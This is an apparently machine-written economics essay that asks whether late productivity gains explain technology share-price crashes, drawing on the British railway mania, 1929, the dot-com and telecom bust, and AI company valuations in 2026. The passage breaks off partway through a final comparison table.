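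The *C* in the formula is the supplier's profit, which may be a small part of what the technology is worth to everyone else. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% at first, and competition then reduced that advantage by roughly a fifth each year. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

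This is an average over half a century of innovations, and it counts only profit above a normal return on capital. A chipmaker with few serious rivals can keep a much larger share. If investors halve their estimate of *C*, the share that suppliers keep, the price halves too, which is the same fall that a delay of about seven years would cause.

A long delay may also reduce the share of the gains that a supplier keeps. If competitors erode a fifth of the supplier's remaining advantage each year while customers are still reorganising, about half of it is gone after three years. The supplier's profits are then smaller as well as later.

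AI developers already have to share the money customers spend. Nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, and Peterson reports that fees were about 16% of those sales. He also cites figures from one cloud platform where OpenAI's volume nearly doubled in a month, while the value of that volume at list prices rose by about 15%.

Peterson supposes that the world spends $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, a figure he chose for illustration. OpenAI and Anthropic would together need 56% of that spending in his main case, but 15% with a 10% discount rate and a 40% cash margin. Customers could benefit greatly from AI in either case, so investors couldn't tell from higher productivity which case they were in.

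### Why would investors misjudge a lag that economists have known about since 1990?

Paul David's comparison of electric motors and computers has been public since 1990. If markets are efficient, meaning that prices already reflect public information, it can't cause share prices to fall in 2026. Investors would need to learn something new, such as that AI's lag is longer than they had assumed.

It is hard to prove that they have made a mistake. Wang and Chen cite the economist Eugene Fama's point that any test of whether the market is right is also a test of the model used to judge it. In the example, a value of about 100 fits a company whose profits start in year six if investors require 10%. It fits equally well if the profits start in year nine and investors require 9%. They might accept the lower return for the insurance that AI shares offer, though the model in *Hedging the Singularity*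 implies that this premium would largely disappear if investors had a complete way to insure themselves against losing their income to AI. (Economists who infer intangible capital from share prices face the same circularity.)

Investors who know that lags happen still don't know how long this one will be, and uncertainty about the date can raise the price. Suppose *N* is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The company is worth 166.7 if profits start at once and 64.3 if they start ten years later, so investors should pay about 115.5, which is 12% more than the 103.5 they would pay if they were certain of five years. If they then learned that *N* was exactly five, the price would fall by 10% although the expected wait hadn't changed. Investors can therefore pay a high price without having forgotten the lag.

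Behavioural economists think investors systematically make the mistake of extrapolation, or expecting recent growth to continue. This is easy to do with a new technology, because suppliers' sales grow while their customers are still investing and have gained little. Wang and Chen add that customers may order more chips than they need during a shortage, and those sales can disappear when supply catches up. An investor who expects a chipmaker's growth to continue may be mistaking its customers' spending for proof that they have already gained from the technology.

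Investors can also push a price too high without being too optimistic on average. Suppose half of them think the company is worth 103.5 and half think it is worth 77.8. Pessimists can act on their view by *short selling*, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If they can't do this, they hold no shares, and the optimists can bid the price up to as much as 103.5, even though the average estimate is 90.6. The price can then fall without any news about productivity, for instance when short selling becomes easier or the optimists run out of money.

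This explanation is more convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic than for large listed companies such as Nvidia. In October 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had shares on a stock exchange, so pessimists had little chance to bet against them directly. Nvidia and other large listed companies are much easier to sell short, so if investors are making a mistake about them, it is more likely to be extrapolation.

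Dated profit forecasts from many technology booms would help to distinguish the two accounts. In an efficient market, profits should beat the forecasts about as often as they fall short, whereas investors who habitually underestimate the lag would repeatedly expect profits too early. A fall in AI shares can't settle the question by itself, because investors can misjudge one lag without being biased.

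## What do economic models predict for share prices as a technology spreads?

Share prices can fall during a technological revolution even when nobody has misjudged how long the gains will take. In some economic models, companies that rely on the old technology lose value as soon as investors see a new one coming. In others, shares in the new technology fall because it has succeeded. Either fall can come before productivity rises, so people could easily mistake the lag for the cause.

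### Old companies lose value first

A start-up adds nothing to the value of the stock market until it lists its shares or a listed company buys it. The companies it may put out of business are mostly listed already. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, concluded that a promising technology can therefore make the whole market fall at first.

Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, turned this into a model. In the working-paper version, *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2000), the economy makes juice, and the only listed assets are apple trees. One day investors learn that orange trees will appear in *T* years. In the extreme case, people will then want only orange juice, and the apple trees will be worthless. Until then each apple tree pays the same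 dividend *D* as before, so its value is

$$V = D \times \frac{1-\beta^{T}}{1-\beta}$$

Here *β* is what a dollar due next year is worth today. If *β* is 0.96, an apple tree that lasts forever is worth 25 times its yearly dividend, and one with only 12 years left is worth 9.7 times. If investors learn that a tree they expected to last forever will die in 12 years, its price drops by 61% that day, although its dividend won't change until the tree dies.

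If these shareholders learned that the orange trees needed 20 years instead of 12, their shares would rise by 44%. The lag hurts investors who own the new technology and helps those who own what it will replace.

American shares followed a similar pattern in the early 1970s. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the market value of American companies fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for about ten years. Intel started advertising its first microprocessor in late 1971. Large companies traded at 19.5 times earnings in December 1972 and at 7.5 times two years later. By 1996 market value had recovered to 132% of GDP, but companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. Much of the rest came from newcomers such as Microsoft, which listed in 1986.

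Hobijn and Jovanovic also checked whether the fall was largest in the industries that later bought the most information technology (IT):

| Sector | IT share of equipment by the mid-1990s | Fall in market value, 1972–74 | Share of 1998 value in companies listed by 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 18% | 45% | 80% |
| Transport, communications and utilities | 39% | 46% | 60% |
| Finance, insurance and property | 42% | 50% | 59% |
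| Other services | 42% | 72% | 22% |

The pattern matches the prediction, but it depends on how IT is measured. When the measure is IT's share of new equipment purchases between 1974 and 1996, all four sectors are between 30% and 34%, with manufacturing highest. Across 52 narrower industries, later use of IT and the later success of newcomers together explained only about a fifth of the differences in how far shares fell. The test also assumes that investors in 1973 could already tell which industries would computerise.

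### Computers, oil or inflation?

Oil is the most obvious possible cause of the fall in American share prices in 1973–74. Oil producers announced an embargo in October 1973, and most of the fall came in the next 15 months. Energy prices rose by 34% relative to other prices over the two years.

But industries that used a lot of energy didn't lose more value than others, and shares didn't crash when energy prices jumped again in 1979–81. Energy was also a small part of most companies' costs. In *Energy, the Stock Market and the Putty-Clay Investment Model*, Wei assumed that a machine's energy needs are fixed once it is installed. Even so, expensive energy explained only about 2% of the fall in the model, mainly because lower wages offset most of the higher fuel bills.

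Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, attributed the crash to new energy-saving equipment rather than to fuel bills. Expensive energy led companies to develop this equipment, which made the old equipment obsolete. In their model, this lowers market value by 24%, nearly half of the actual fall. Manufacturing industries that later cut their energy costs the most tended to lose more value in 1973–74, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Hobijn and Jovanovic's correlation for IT, in a broader set of industries, was also weak (0.35).

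Inflation could have lowered share prices in two ways. Martin Feldstein and Lawrence Summers pointed out that companies deduct the original cost of a machine from their taxable profits over several years, and high inflation makes those deductions worth less. Franco Modigliani suspected that investors made a mistake. Suppose profits of 10 grow by 2% a year and investors require 7%, so a company is worth 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200. Inflation of 5% should leave this unchanged, because it raises the growth of profits and the required return equally. Investors who raise the required return to 12% but forget that profits will grow faster too would pay only 100. (The figures are invented.)

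Good news about computers does not easily explain both the fall in share prices in 1973–74 and the stagnation of the American economy. Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, found that such news could lower share prices by as much as they fell, but only if it also set off a strong expansion. In the published version (Peralta-Alva, 2007), the model fitted the economy better when he combined the news with the productivity slowdown.

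Several of these causes probably contributed to the slump, so it is poor evidence for how much a new technology lowers the value of old companies. Broader evidence supports the idea that their value falls somewhat. In late twentieth-century America, a few companies gained from new technology and many lost. *Productivity growth and stock returns* (2020) reports that in that period a company's shares tended to rise when its own productivity grew faster, but the market as a whole tended to do worse when productivity across all companies grew faster.

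Greenwood and Jovanovic's model explains why old companies lose value but not why new ones would crash, so it was less useful for predicting what would happen to the newcomers. In 1999 they interpreted high share prices as an optimistic forecast of profits, which also implied faster productivity growth. In June 2000 Jovanovic compared the internet companies with those that had listed in the 1920s, which did very well in the long run despite the crash of 1929. He expected the surviving internet companies to more than make up for the failures. By October 2002 the Nasdaq index had fallen back to its 1996 level.

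### A technology that might not work

Pástor and Veronesi (2009) offered a reason in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*. In their model, investors own the whole economy, which starts with a single technology that produces about 12.2% of the value of its capital each year. (They call this output per unit of capital "productivity", but it is neither of the two usual measures.) Then a new technology appears that would change the figure by an unknown amount, *ψ*. The investors' best guess for *ψ* is zero, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, so they consider the technology as likely to lower the figure as to raise it.

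Converting the whole economy straight away would mean taking a big risk for no expected gain. The investors do better to try the technology out in a few small companies, which costs them nothing in the model and teaches them how good it is. After eight years they decide whether to adopt it everywhere, and they can't reverse the decision. They adopt it if

$$\hat\psi \;\ge\; \frac{-\ln(1-\kappa)}{A} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma-1)\,A\,\hat\sigma^{2}$$

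The left side is the gain investors now expect. On the right, *κ* is the share of capital that conversion uses up (10%), *γ* is the investors' aversion to risk (4), and *A* is roughly the number of years they have left to benefit (18). The remaining uncertainty, *σ̂*, is about 3.5 points, because they learn little from eight years of watching small companies.

With these numbers, the investors need an expected gain of about 3.9 points, nearly a third of what the old technology produces. Conversion costs account for only 0.6 points of that, and the other 3.3 compensate for risk. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 technologies, and about 2% met the threshold.

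The lag in this model arises because investors hold back while they find out whether the technology works, not because anyone is slow or badly organised. Pástor and Veronesi mention electric power as an example, but the factory owners in Devine's history mostly knew that motors worked and had other reasons to wait.

### Why success can make the shares fall

Good news about the technology raises the profits investors expect from the small companies that already use it. It also makes those companies' shares riskier, because the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt the technology, and investors could then no longer protect themselves from its failure by owning other investments.

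Suppose a share will pay 200 if the technology works well and 50 if it works badly, with equal chances. While only a few small companies use the technology, its failure would barely affect an investor's other wealth. She can spread the risk over many holdings, so she pays the average, 125.

Once the whole economy uses the technology, her other wealth rises by 20% in the good case and falls by 20% in the bad one. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth about five times as much to her in the bad case. She therefore gives the 50 five times as much weight as the 200:

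(200 + 5 × 50) ÷ 6 = 75

The share has lost 40% of its value, and its average payoff is still 125. (I have made up these figures, except for the risk aversion.)

The effect in the full model can be even larger. If the expected gain ends up just below the threshold, nobody adopts the technology, and if it ends up just above, everybody does. The technology looks practically the same in both cases, but with Pástor and Veronesi's numbers, their formula gives share prices for the early users that are about 80% lower if everybody adopts it than if nobody does.

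Early on, adoption across the economy is so unlikely that good news about the technology's productivity mostly raises expected profits, and the technology's shares go up. Later, such news mostly raises the chance of adoption, which would expose the whole economy to the technology's risk, so the shares go down. Near the end, disappointing news about productivity would push the shares up, because investors would think adoption less likely.

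In the average simulated revolution, the market value of the early users falls relative to their capital for five years. In one revolution in ten, the fall takes less than 2.6 years. Other companies' shares fall too, but by less. The *beta* of the early users' shares, which is how much they typically move when other shares move by 1%, doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 in the second half of the revolution.

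In this economy, shares in the new technology fall while productivity elsewhere stays flat, and productivity starts to rise just as the shares reach their lowest point. Investors have become convinced that the technology works, though they would appear to have lost patience with how long it was taking. The delay in productivity gains coincides with the fall in share prices but does not cause it.

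The speed of adoption is one way to tell the two explanations apart. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, share prices rose and fell more when investors had six years to decide instead of eight, because they knew less about the technology when they adopted it. If late gains caused the fall, one would expect it to be larger when adoption was slow.

### Railways and the internet

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American railways before the Civil War and on the internet. For the internet, they used the Nasdaq index to represent the new technology and the older American exchanges for the rest of the economy.

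| | Railways | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Date of wide adoption, according to the model | about 1857 | 2002 |
| Beta of the new shares | 0.2 in 1850, 1.8 in 1856 | 1.0 in 1997, 2.0 in 2002 |
| Fall in the new shares | 58%, 1853–57 | about 75%, 2000–02 |
| Other shares | fell by 34% | rose and fell much less |

The rise in beta is the best evidence for the model, since Pástor and Veronesi predicted it from the theory and an ordinary bubble needn't cause it. Sreedhar Bharath and Siva Viswanathan found some further support in a study of 252 established firms that launched commercial websites. Firms that launched them before March 2000 took on more company-specific risk, while those that launched them later became more exposed to market-wide risk. But Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips found that the model's predictions about risk held in competitive industries and not in concentrated ones, so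 they may not hold for chips and cloud computing, which are both concentrated.

The railway evidence is thin. Pástor and Veronesi had usable returns for at most five railway shares in any month before 1848, and they estimated each beta from 36 monthly returns. There was also a banking panic in 1857. Railways had raised nearly half their capital by selling bonds, and debt makes shares more sensitive to the market as their price falls, so beta could have risen for that reason alone. Investors in the mid-1850s were also unlikely to still doubt that railways would spread, since the country already had 9,000 miles of track in 1850 and trains from the East reached Chicago in 1853.

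The timing of productivity growth is a problem for the internet test. In the model, productivity across the economy starts to rise when everyone adopts the technology, which should be in 2002. Pástor and Veronesi show that total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year in the 1990s and by 2.5% a year in the three years to 2004. But output per hour had been growing faster since about 1995, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Growth sped up again after 2000, which helps their case, but the whole surge was over by about 2004.

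Moving the adoption date back to 1995 would match the productivity figures but not the share prices. The Nasdaq quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, when under the model it should have been at or past its low point. Pástor and Veronesi chose 2002 partly because share prices stopped falling and beta peaked that year, so neither fact is independent evidence for the date. Productivity was the main check from outside the stock market, and it mostly supports an earlier date.

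For the railways, Pástor and Veronesi found productivity figures only for every tenth year. Output per farm worker grew faster in the 1860s than in any other decade of the century, which fits adoption in 1857 but also adoption several years earlier or later.

### Can the model predict a correction in AI shares?

In August 2026 five economists at the European Central Bank used this research to argue in *The AI boom* that a correction was "likely" (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). They noted that American share prices were close to their highest level ever relative to the previous ten years' earnings. They argued that if investors are rational, the risk premium will rise as AI spreads through the economy, and this will probably lower prices more than growing profits raise them. If investors are overconfident, prices will fall when the confidence fades. They expected a correction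 in either case, but couldn't say when.

This is an odd conclusion to draw from Pástor and Veronesi's model, in which investors never expect prices to fall. Across all 50,000 simulations, the average return was exactly what investors had required. The boom and bust appears only among the 2% of technologies that succeeded, and nobody could have identified those in advance. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns are visible only in hindsight.

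If investors already know that AI is one of the 2%, they should already require the higher risk premium, and the fall in share prices should be behind us. Anyone who uses the rational model to predict a further fall has to be more confident than the market that AI will transform the economy.

The BIS evidence also doesn't fit the late stage of the model, because risk premia shrank when the spread of AI should have been raising them. AI doesn't look much like the early stage either, in which the new companies are too small to affect anyone's wealth. Andersson and her co-authors estimate that euro area households alone have about €440 billion invested in American technology shares, mostly through funds and often without realising how concentrated the risk is.

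The model does allow a weaker version of the prediction, in which investors expect valuations (prices relative to earnings or capital) to fall but don't expect prices themselves to fall. In the simulations, the early users' valuations drifted down even when the technology failed to spread, partly because investors became less uncertain about it. Shareholders still earned a normal return on average, because the companies' capital kept growing.

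The other version is almost true by definition. Andersson and colleagues predict that prices will fall from whatever level they have reached "at some point in the future", and they accept that prices could be much higher after the fall than they are now. American share indexes fall by 10% from a recent high every couple of years on average, with or without a technological revolution. The Nasdaq's correction in November 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the argument was right.

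The advice to prepare for a correction is sound even if nobody can say how likely one is. A fall in share prices would force investment funds to sell shares to repay their customers, and governments and central banks have less room to respond than they had in 2000.

### Perez and the behavioural accounts

The economist Carlota Perez expects a crash in the middle of every technological revolution. In her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she divides each revolution into two periods of roughly 20 to 30 years. During *installation*, investors put large sums into new companies and infrastructure until speculation becomes excessive and prices crash. During *deployment*, established producers take over from financiers, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. Governments usually have to reform finance and other institutions before deployment can go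 well.

Perez can explain overbuilding, which Pástor and Veronesi's model leaves out. Investors in the model put almost no money into the new technology until they adopt it, so, as Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge, it can't account for the optical fibre that companies laid in the 1990s and never used. For Perez, overbuilding is a normal part of installation, and the cheap infrastructure it leaves behind helps the next generation of users.

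Perez's sequence fits the productivity figures less well. She treats the crashes of 1929 and 2000 as turning points between installation and deployment. But total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew fastest in the ten years before 1929, and the productivity surge from computers began five years before the crash of 2000 and ended about four years after it. Perez can answer that deployment means widely shared prosperity, which came to America after 1945, rather than a few years of fast productivity growth. That answer makes her theory harder to refute, because the good period can start whenever the institutions are ready.

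Behavioural economists attribute the boom to overconfident investors and expect prices to fall when that confidence fades, whether or not the technology has changed. They predict that buying at the top of a boom is a bad investment on average, whereas in Pástor and Veronesi's model it is a fair one when averaged over the technologies that failed as well as those that succeeded.

Here is how the explanations differ:

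| Explanation | Which shares fall | What sets off the fall | What would make it larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late gains | Suppliers and others priced for early gains | News that the gains are further away | Slower adoption |
| Hobijn and Jovanovic | Companies tied to the old technology | News that a better one is coming | Faster arrival of the new technology |
| Pástor and Veronesi | Mainly early users of the new technology | Near-certainty that everyone will adopt it | Faster adoption and more uncertainty |
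| Perez | Companies at the centre of the speculation | The end of a financial mania | More speculation and overbuilding |
| Behavioural | Whatever investors have overpaid for | Fading confidence | More overconfidence |

The evidence on steep run-ups that Wang and Chen reviewed doesn't fully support either view, since crashes become more likely but average returns aren't reliably lower. Pástor and Veronesi themselves think investors' biases could be part of the explanation, but argue that they can't be all of it because behavioural models usually give no reason for beta to rise. That is a fair point about the models, but a market-wide panic that hits technology shares hardest would also raise beta.

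## Did earlier technology crashes happen because gains came late?

Late gains explain part of the collapse in British railway shares in the 1840s, but little of the American crashes of 1929 and 2000. Productivity had been growing unusually fast for years before both American crashes. Railway companies in the 1840s and telecom companies in the 1990s had also built several routes to the same places, a problem unrelated to how quickly customers learn to use a technology.

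### British railways: the traffic came, but the dividends didn't recover

British railways took in about £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, estimates that investors were implicitly counting on revenue of about £60 million by 1850–52, which would have been more than 10% of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. An index of railway share prices fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849.

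Railway revenue reached £109 million in 1905, so investors seem to have been right about the technology but to have expected the revenue too soon. Odlyzko partly agrees, writing that society adopted railways "at its own speed", which was slower than promoters and investors had expected.

But the revenue of 1905 came from a much bigger network, which somebody had to pay for. Shareholders needed revenue to grow in proportion to the track and the money spent on it. Odlyzko's figures show how long that took (the last column divides his revenue by his total for capital invested):

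| Year | Miles open | Revenue | Revenue per mile | Revenue per £100 invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £6.1m | £2,499 | £6.9 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £9.8m | £1,833 | £4.8 |
| 1852 | 7,336 | £15.0m | £2,045 | £5.6 |
| 1856 | 8,707 | £22.0m | £2,527 | £7.2 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £26.4m | £2,530 | £7.6 |

Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, found that railway dividends fell from 7.0% of the capital shareholders had paid in to 2.7% by the end of 1850. Dividends recovered slowly in the 1850s and by 1870 were still well below their old peak. Traffic had caught up with the track by 1856, eleven years after share prices peaked, so dividends should have recovered at about that time if delay had been the whole problem.

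High costs were one reason. According to Odlyzko, the new lines cost about 50% more to build than planned. Working expenses took about 50% of revenue instead of the expected 40%, and revenue was 30 to 40% below forecast. The official forecasts had promised a profit of about 7% of capital. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each mistake mattered:

| What went wrong | Profit as a share of capital |
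|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0% |
| Revenue 35% lower | 4.6% |
| Construction 50% dearer | 4.7% |
| Working expenses at half of revenue | 5.8% |
| All three | 2.5% |

The revenue shortfall lowered returns about as much as expensive construction did. Even a line that carried all its forecast traffic from the first day would have earned only 3.9% after both cost overruns. Government bonds paid about 3% at the time, and investors considered 5% a normal return on shares.

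Investors were hoping for a return of about 10%, because they thought the official forecasts were too cautious. The forecasters, known as traffic takers, counted the passengers on existing road coaches and assumed that a railway would double the number. In the 1830s their revenue forecasts were almost exactly right. Passenger numbers were far higher than forecast, but many people travelled only part of the way and paid only part of the fare. Railway companies publicised the passenger numbers, and investors took the full trains as proof that revenue had beaten the forecasts too.

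### Several lines to the same town

People took up rail travel quickly. According to Campbell and Turner, the length of the network grew by 205% during the 1840s and the number of passengers by 180%. Passenger revenue grew by only 109%, so revenue per passenger fell by about a quarter. This was partly because an 1844 law made companies run at least one cheap train a day, and partly because of competition.

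To measure competition between railways, Campbell and Turner took the timetables of 1843 and 1850, deleted one stretch of line at a time, and looked for another route. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no substitute, but by 1850 only 18% of those same stretches had none.

In 1843, for example, the London and South Western Railway had the whole 80-mile route from London to Southampton to itself. By 1850 a passenger could take a route just eight miles longer, travelling the first 56 miles with the Great Western and paying the London and South Western only for the last 32.

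A company often built the competing line itself. Among established companies, the share of routes with no alternative line fell from 72% to 32%, but the share with no alternative run by another company fell only from 85% to 66%. Managers built lines they expected to lose money because they feared a rival would build them otherwise. Campbell and Turner compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by building, even though all would do better if none did. In support, they found that companies with larger networks earned higher returns in 1850, though they had full profit figures for only 17 companies.

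The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in one of the companies that expanded, the York and North Midland. The company had issued them at £50, and they had once risen to £120, but by late 1849 they were worth £20. Campbell and Turner cite an estimate that the company's older lines still earned 10.1% in 1850, while the lines it added during the boom, which belonged to the same shareholders, lost 0.3%.

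### Why railway shares turned in 1845

Campbell (2010) points out in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* that railway share prices peaked in August 1845, but dividends kept rising until July 1847. Disappointing results therefore can't have started the fall. In the autumn of 1845, promoters announced more than 1,200 new railways, and Campbell and Turner think this made investors realise how much competition was coming. The harvest was also poor that year, and interest rates rose.

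The way investors paid for shares made things worse. Most new companies asked for a small deposit and collected the rest in instalments, known as *calls*, as construction went on. Suppose a share costs £20 in total and the buyer has paid £2. If investors decide that the finished share will be worth £22, the part-paid share is worth about £4, and the buyer has doubled her money. If they decide it will be worth £18, the part-paid share is worth nothing, and she still owes £18. (The figures are invented.)

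*Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010) found that during the boom, investors had paid on average less than 10% of what they owed on their shares. By the peak, almost 200 new railways had listed their shares, but together they had only enough money to build about 20. The companies demanded the rest from shareholders over the next few years, and Campbell finds that these demands pushed share prices down. Railway construction took about 7% of GDP in 1847, and Britain had a severe financial crisis that autumn.

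People at the time blamed the calls too, and many expected prices to rebound once construction stopped. Odlyzko thinks this was part of the delusion, because the finished lines could never have earned enough. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey that investors could have used to work this out, yet shares took three more years to reach their lowest point. The calls help explain why people had to sell, but not why dividends stayed low after the calls ended.

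Campbell doesn't think there was a bubble. He compared established railways with 20 large companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks. Railway shares were no more expensive than the others once he allowed for risk, current dividends and later dividend growth. But investors in 1845 had to guess at that later growth. Without it in the comparison, railway shares were significantly more expensive for 31 to 110 weeks, depending on the method. The comparison also leaves out the new companies, which included the worst investments.

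Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found very few naive investors among the buyers in the records, and railway insiders did no better than other experienced people. Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill both invested.

The wider economy did gain late. Crafts estimates that railways added more to British productivity growth between 1850 and 1870 than in the two decades before. Dividends were poor in those years, so shareholders did not recover when the gains arrived. Strong demand also attracted more building. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes a second boom that added about as much track as the first, helped by opaque accounting and new ways of raising money.

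### 1929: productivity had already surged

After a long delay, electric power began raising productivity about ten years before the crash of 1929, so investors that October were no longer waiting for those gains.

Investors also seem to have had some idea which companies owned good inventions. Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, studied how the stock market valued companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. Patents added more to a company's value in the 1920s than in the 1910s, as investors responded to better inventions, and this was an important reason share prices rose. The crash did not significantly change the value of patents relative to physical capital such as buildings and machines. If investors had suddenly realised that new inventions would pay off late, patents should have lost more value than factories that were already producing.

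Investors could still have overpaid for both patents and factories, so this doesn't prove that share prices were reasonable. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, used more than a million patents to study bubbles in general. An innovation raised its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justified, while competitors' share prices barely moved, although their profits suffered. Adding up the share prices in such an industry would therefore overstate its value. Railway investors in 1845 made a similar mistake when they valued each line as if the others would not take its traffic.

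Industry share prices also suggest that 1929 was less of a technology crash than 2000. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, record how industries performed in the two years after their shares had doubled. (Robin Greenwood is a different economist from the Greenwood who modelled the arrival of computers.) Subtracting each industry's lead or lag from its return gives the return on the whole market:

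| Industry | Date of run-up | Return over next two years | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles | March 1928 | −22% | +36% |
| Electrical equipment | January 1929 | −41% | −33% |
| Chemicals | January 1929 | −47% | −32% |
| Utilities | July 1929 | −45% | −49% |
| Computer hardware | March 1999 | −32% | −7% |
| Computer software | March 1999 | −36% | −7% |
| Electronic equipment | December 1999 | −56% | −19% |

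Car makers did far worse than the market in 1928–30, but the other three industries of the 1920s fell roughly as far as the market. Electric utilities, which sold the power that made the new factories possible, did slightly better. In 2000 the technology industries did much worse than the market.

Credit is a more plausible cause of the 1929 crash than late gains from technology. Many people had bought shares with borrowed money, and the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since early 1928. Industrial production was already falling when shares crashed. Economic historians still disagree about what set off the panic, and it is hard to say how much share prices would have fallen without the Depression that followed.

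### Internet and telecom shares, 2000–02

The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, in the middle of a surge in American productivity that lasted from about 1995 to 2004. Firms' spending on information technology grew by 24% a year between 1995 and 2000, after adjusting for falling prices, then fell by nearly 11% in 2001. The firms buying the technology kept getting more productive while their suppliers lost sales, which is the opposite of what one would expect if late gains had caused the crash.

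The argument works better for internet companies alone. Selling things online had added very little to the productivity surge, so someone who bought shares in an online shop in 1999 was buying before the gains came. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% and took about ten years to regain their peak.

Even so, internet shares may have fallen for a reason other than bad news about online sales. *DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2001) links the collapse to a rise in the number of people who could sell. Short selling of internet shares was already about as high as it could go, so pessimists had little further influence on the price. But founders and early investors usually agree not to sell for some months after a company lists its shares, an agreement called a *lockup*. As lockups expired, these insiders became free to sell. The published version of the paper reports that internet shares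 then did worse than expected by as much as 33%.

This fits the idea that optimists had been setting the price. Investors know in advance when lockups expire, so they learn nothing new about the technology when one does. But insiders still needed a reason to sell, and one possible reason is that they expected profits to come later than the optimists did. The lockup evidence explains when prices fell better than it explains why they had been so high.

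Telecom companies had a problem more like the railways'. Executives at WorldCom, a large network operator, told audiences that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days, or growing nearly thirteenfold a year, when it was roughly doubling each year. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom to new technology and new regulation, and concludes that industry forecasts were highly inaccurate.

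Traffic that doubles every year is still growing very fast, and one network might have earned a good return from it. But many companies built networks at once. In Washington in the late 1990s, Gerena writes, telecom companies dug up the same streets to lay cable next to cable another company had just laid. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenches.

Telecom companies had also borrowed heavily. Noam (2006) puts the industry's debt at more than $1 trillion worldwide and the loss in share values at $4 trillion. Capital investment fell by half, and equipment makers collapsed too. A telecom company with large interest payments may fail before traffic arrives, even if a company with no debt could wait for it. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, when internet traffic was at a record high.

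Noam dates the telecom industry's recovery to 2004 but doubts that it will last, because he expects booms and busts to become common there. Some of the largest profits from the internet went to companies whose shares investors could not buy in 2000. Google, for example, did not list its shares until 2004, and Odlyzko notes that even after the crash it was not clear that the company had a workable business. The Nasdaq index took until 2015 to regain its peak, and by then its membership had changed a great deal.

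### How often does a steep rise end in a crash?

These three cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often a boom in technology shares ends in a crash. Robin Greenwood and his co-authors instead looked for every American industry whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 between 1928 and 2012. They counted a crash if the shares then fell by 40% or more from any point in the next two years. By this definition, 21 of the 40 crashed.

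The risk of a crash was higher after steeper rises:

| Minimum rise over two years, and minimum lead over the market | American cases | Share that crashed | Share that crashed in other countries | American return compared with the market, next two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 36% | +3 points |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 42% | +1 |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 50% | 0 |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 53% | −14 |
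| 150% | 15 | 80% | 67% | −10 |
| Any two-year period | – | 14% | 24% | +4 |

After an industry's stocks rose 100%, they crashed about half the time, but the average industry still did as well as the market because the ones that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. Returns look worse after rises of 125% or more, but there were few such cases, so the result could be chance.

Even an investor who correctly predicted a crash could lose money by acting too soon. In the 21 American crashes, prices rose by another 30% on average after the shares had first doubled, and peaked about six months later. Computer hardware shares reached that point in March 1999 and then rose by another 113% over 17 months. Someone who sold them short that March would have lost more than the original bet before prices turned. In four other cases, prices peaked in the same month that the shares first doubled.

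Software had three of these steep rises. After the first, in 1978, shares gained another 128% in two years, and after the second, in 1992, they gained 42%. Both rises came in the long period when computers had not yet raised national productivity growth. Software shares crashed only after the third rise, in 1999, when productivity was growing fast. This is the opposite of what one would expect if late productivity gains caused crashes, but three cases in one industry are too few to settle the question, and the industry had only 14 listed companies in 1978.

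Prices were also more likely to crash if they had risen abruptly or become more volatile, if newer companies' shares had risen more than older companies', or if many companies had issued new shares. In March 1999, 48% of software companies had issued a substantial amount of new stock in the previous year. An industry's sales growth did not help to predict which American booms would crash. How investors finance a boom seems to matter more than how fast its companies grow.

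Eight of the 21 American crashes belong to the booms of the late 1920s and late 1990s, so the sample is smaller than it looks. It also includes tobacco, restaurants and coal. Since shares can double and crash without any new technology, the evidence gives a rough probability of a crash but does little to explain the cause.

### Which explanation fits best?

Judged by what happened before and after prices turned, the explanations compare as follows:

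| Explanation | British railways | United States, 1929 | Internet and telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late gains | Partial fit | Poor fit | Partial fit for internet companies, poor for the economy |
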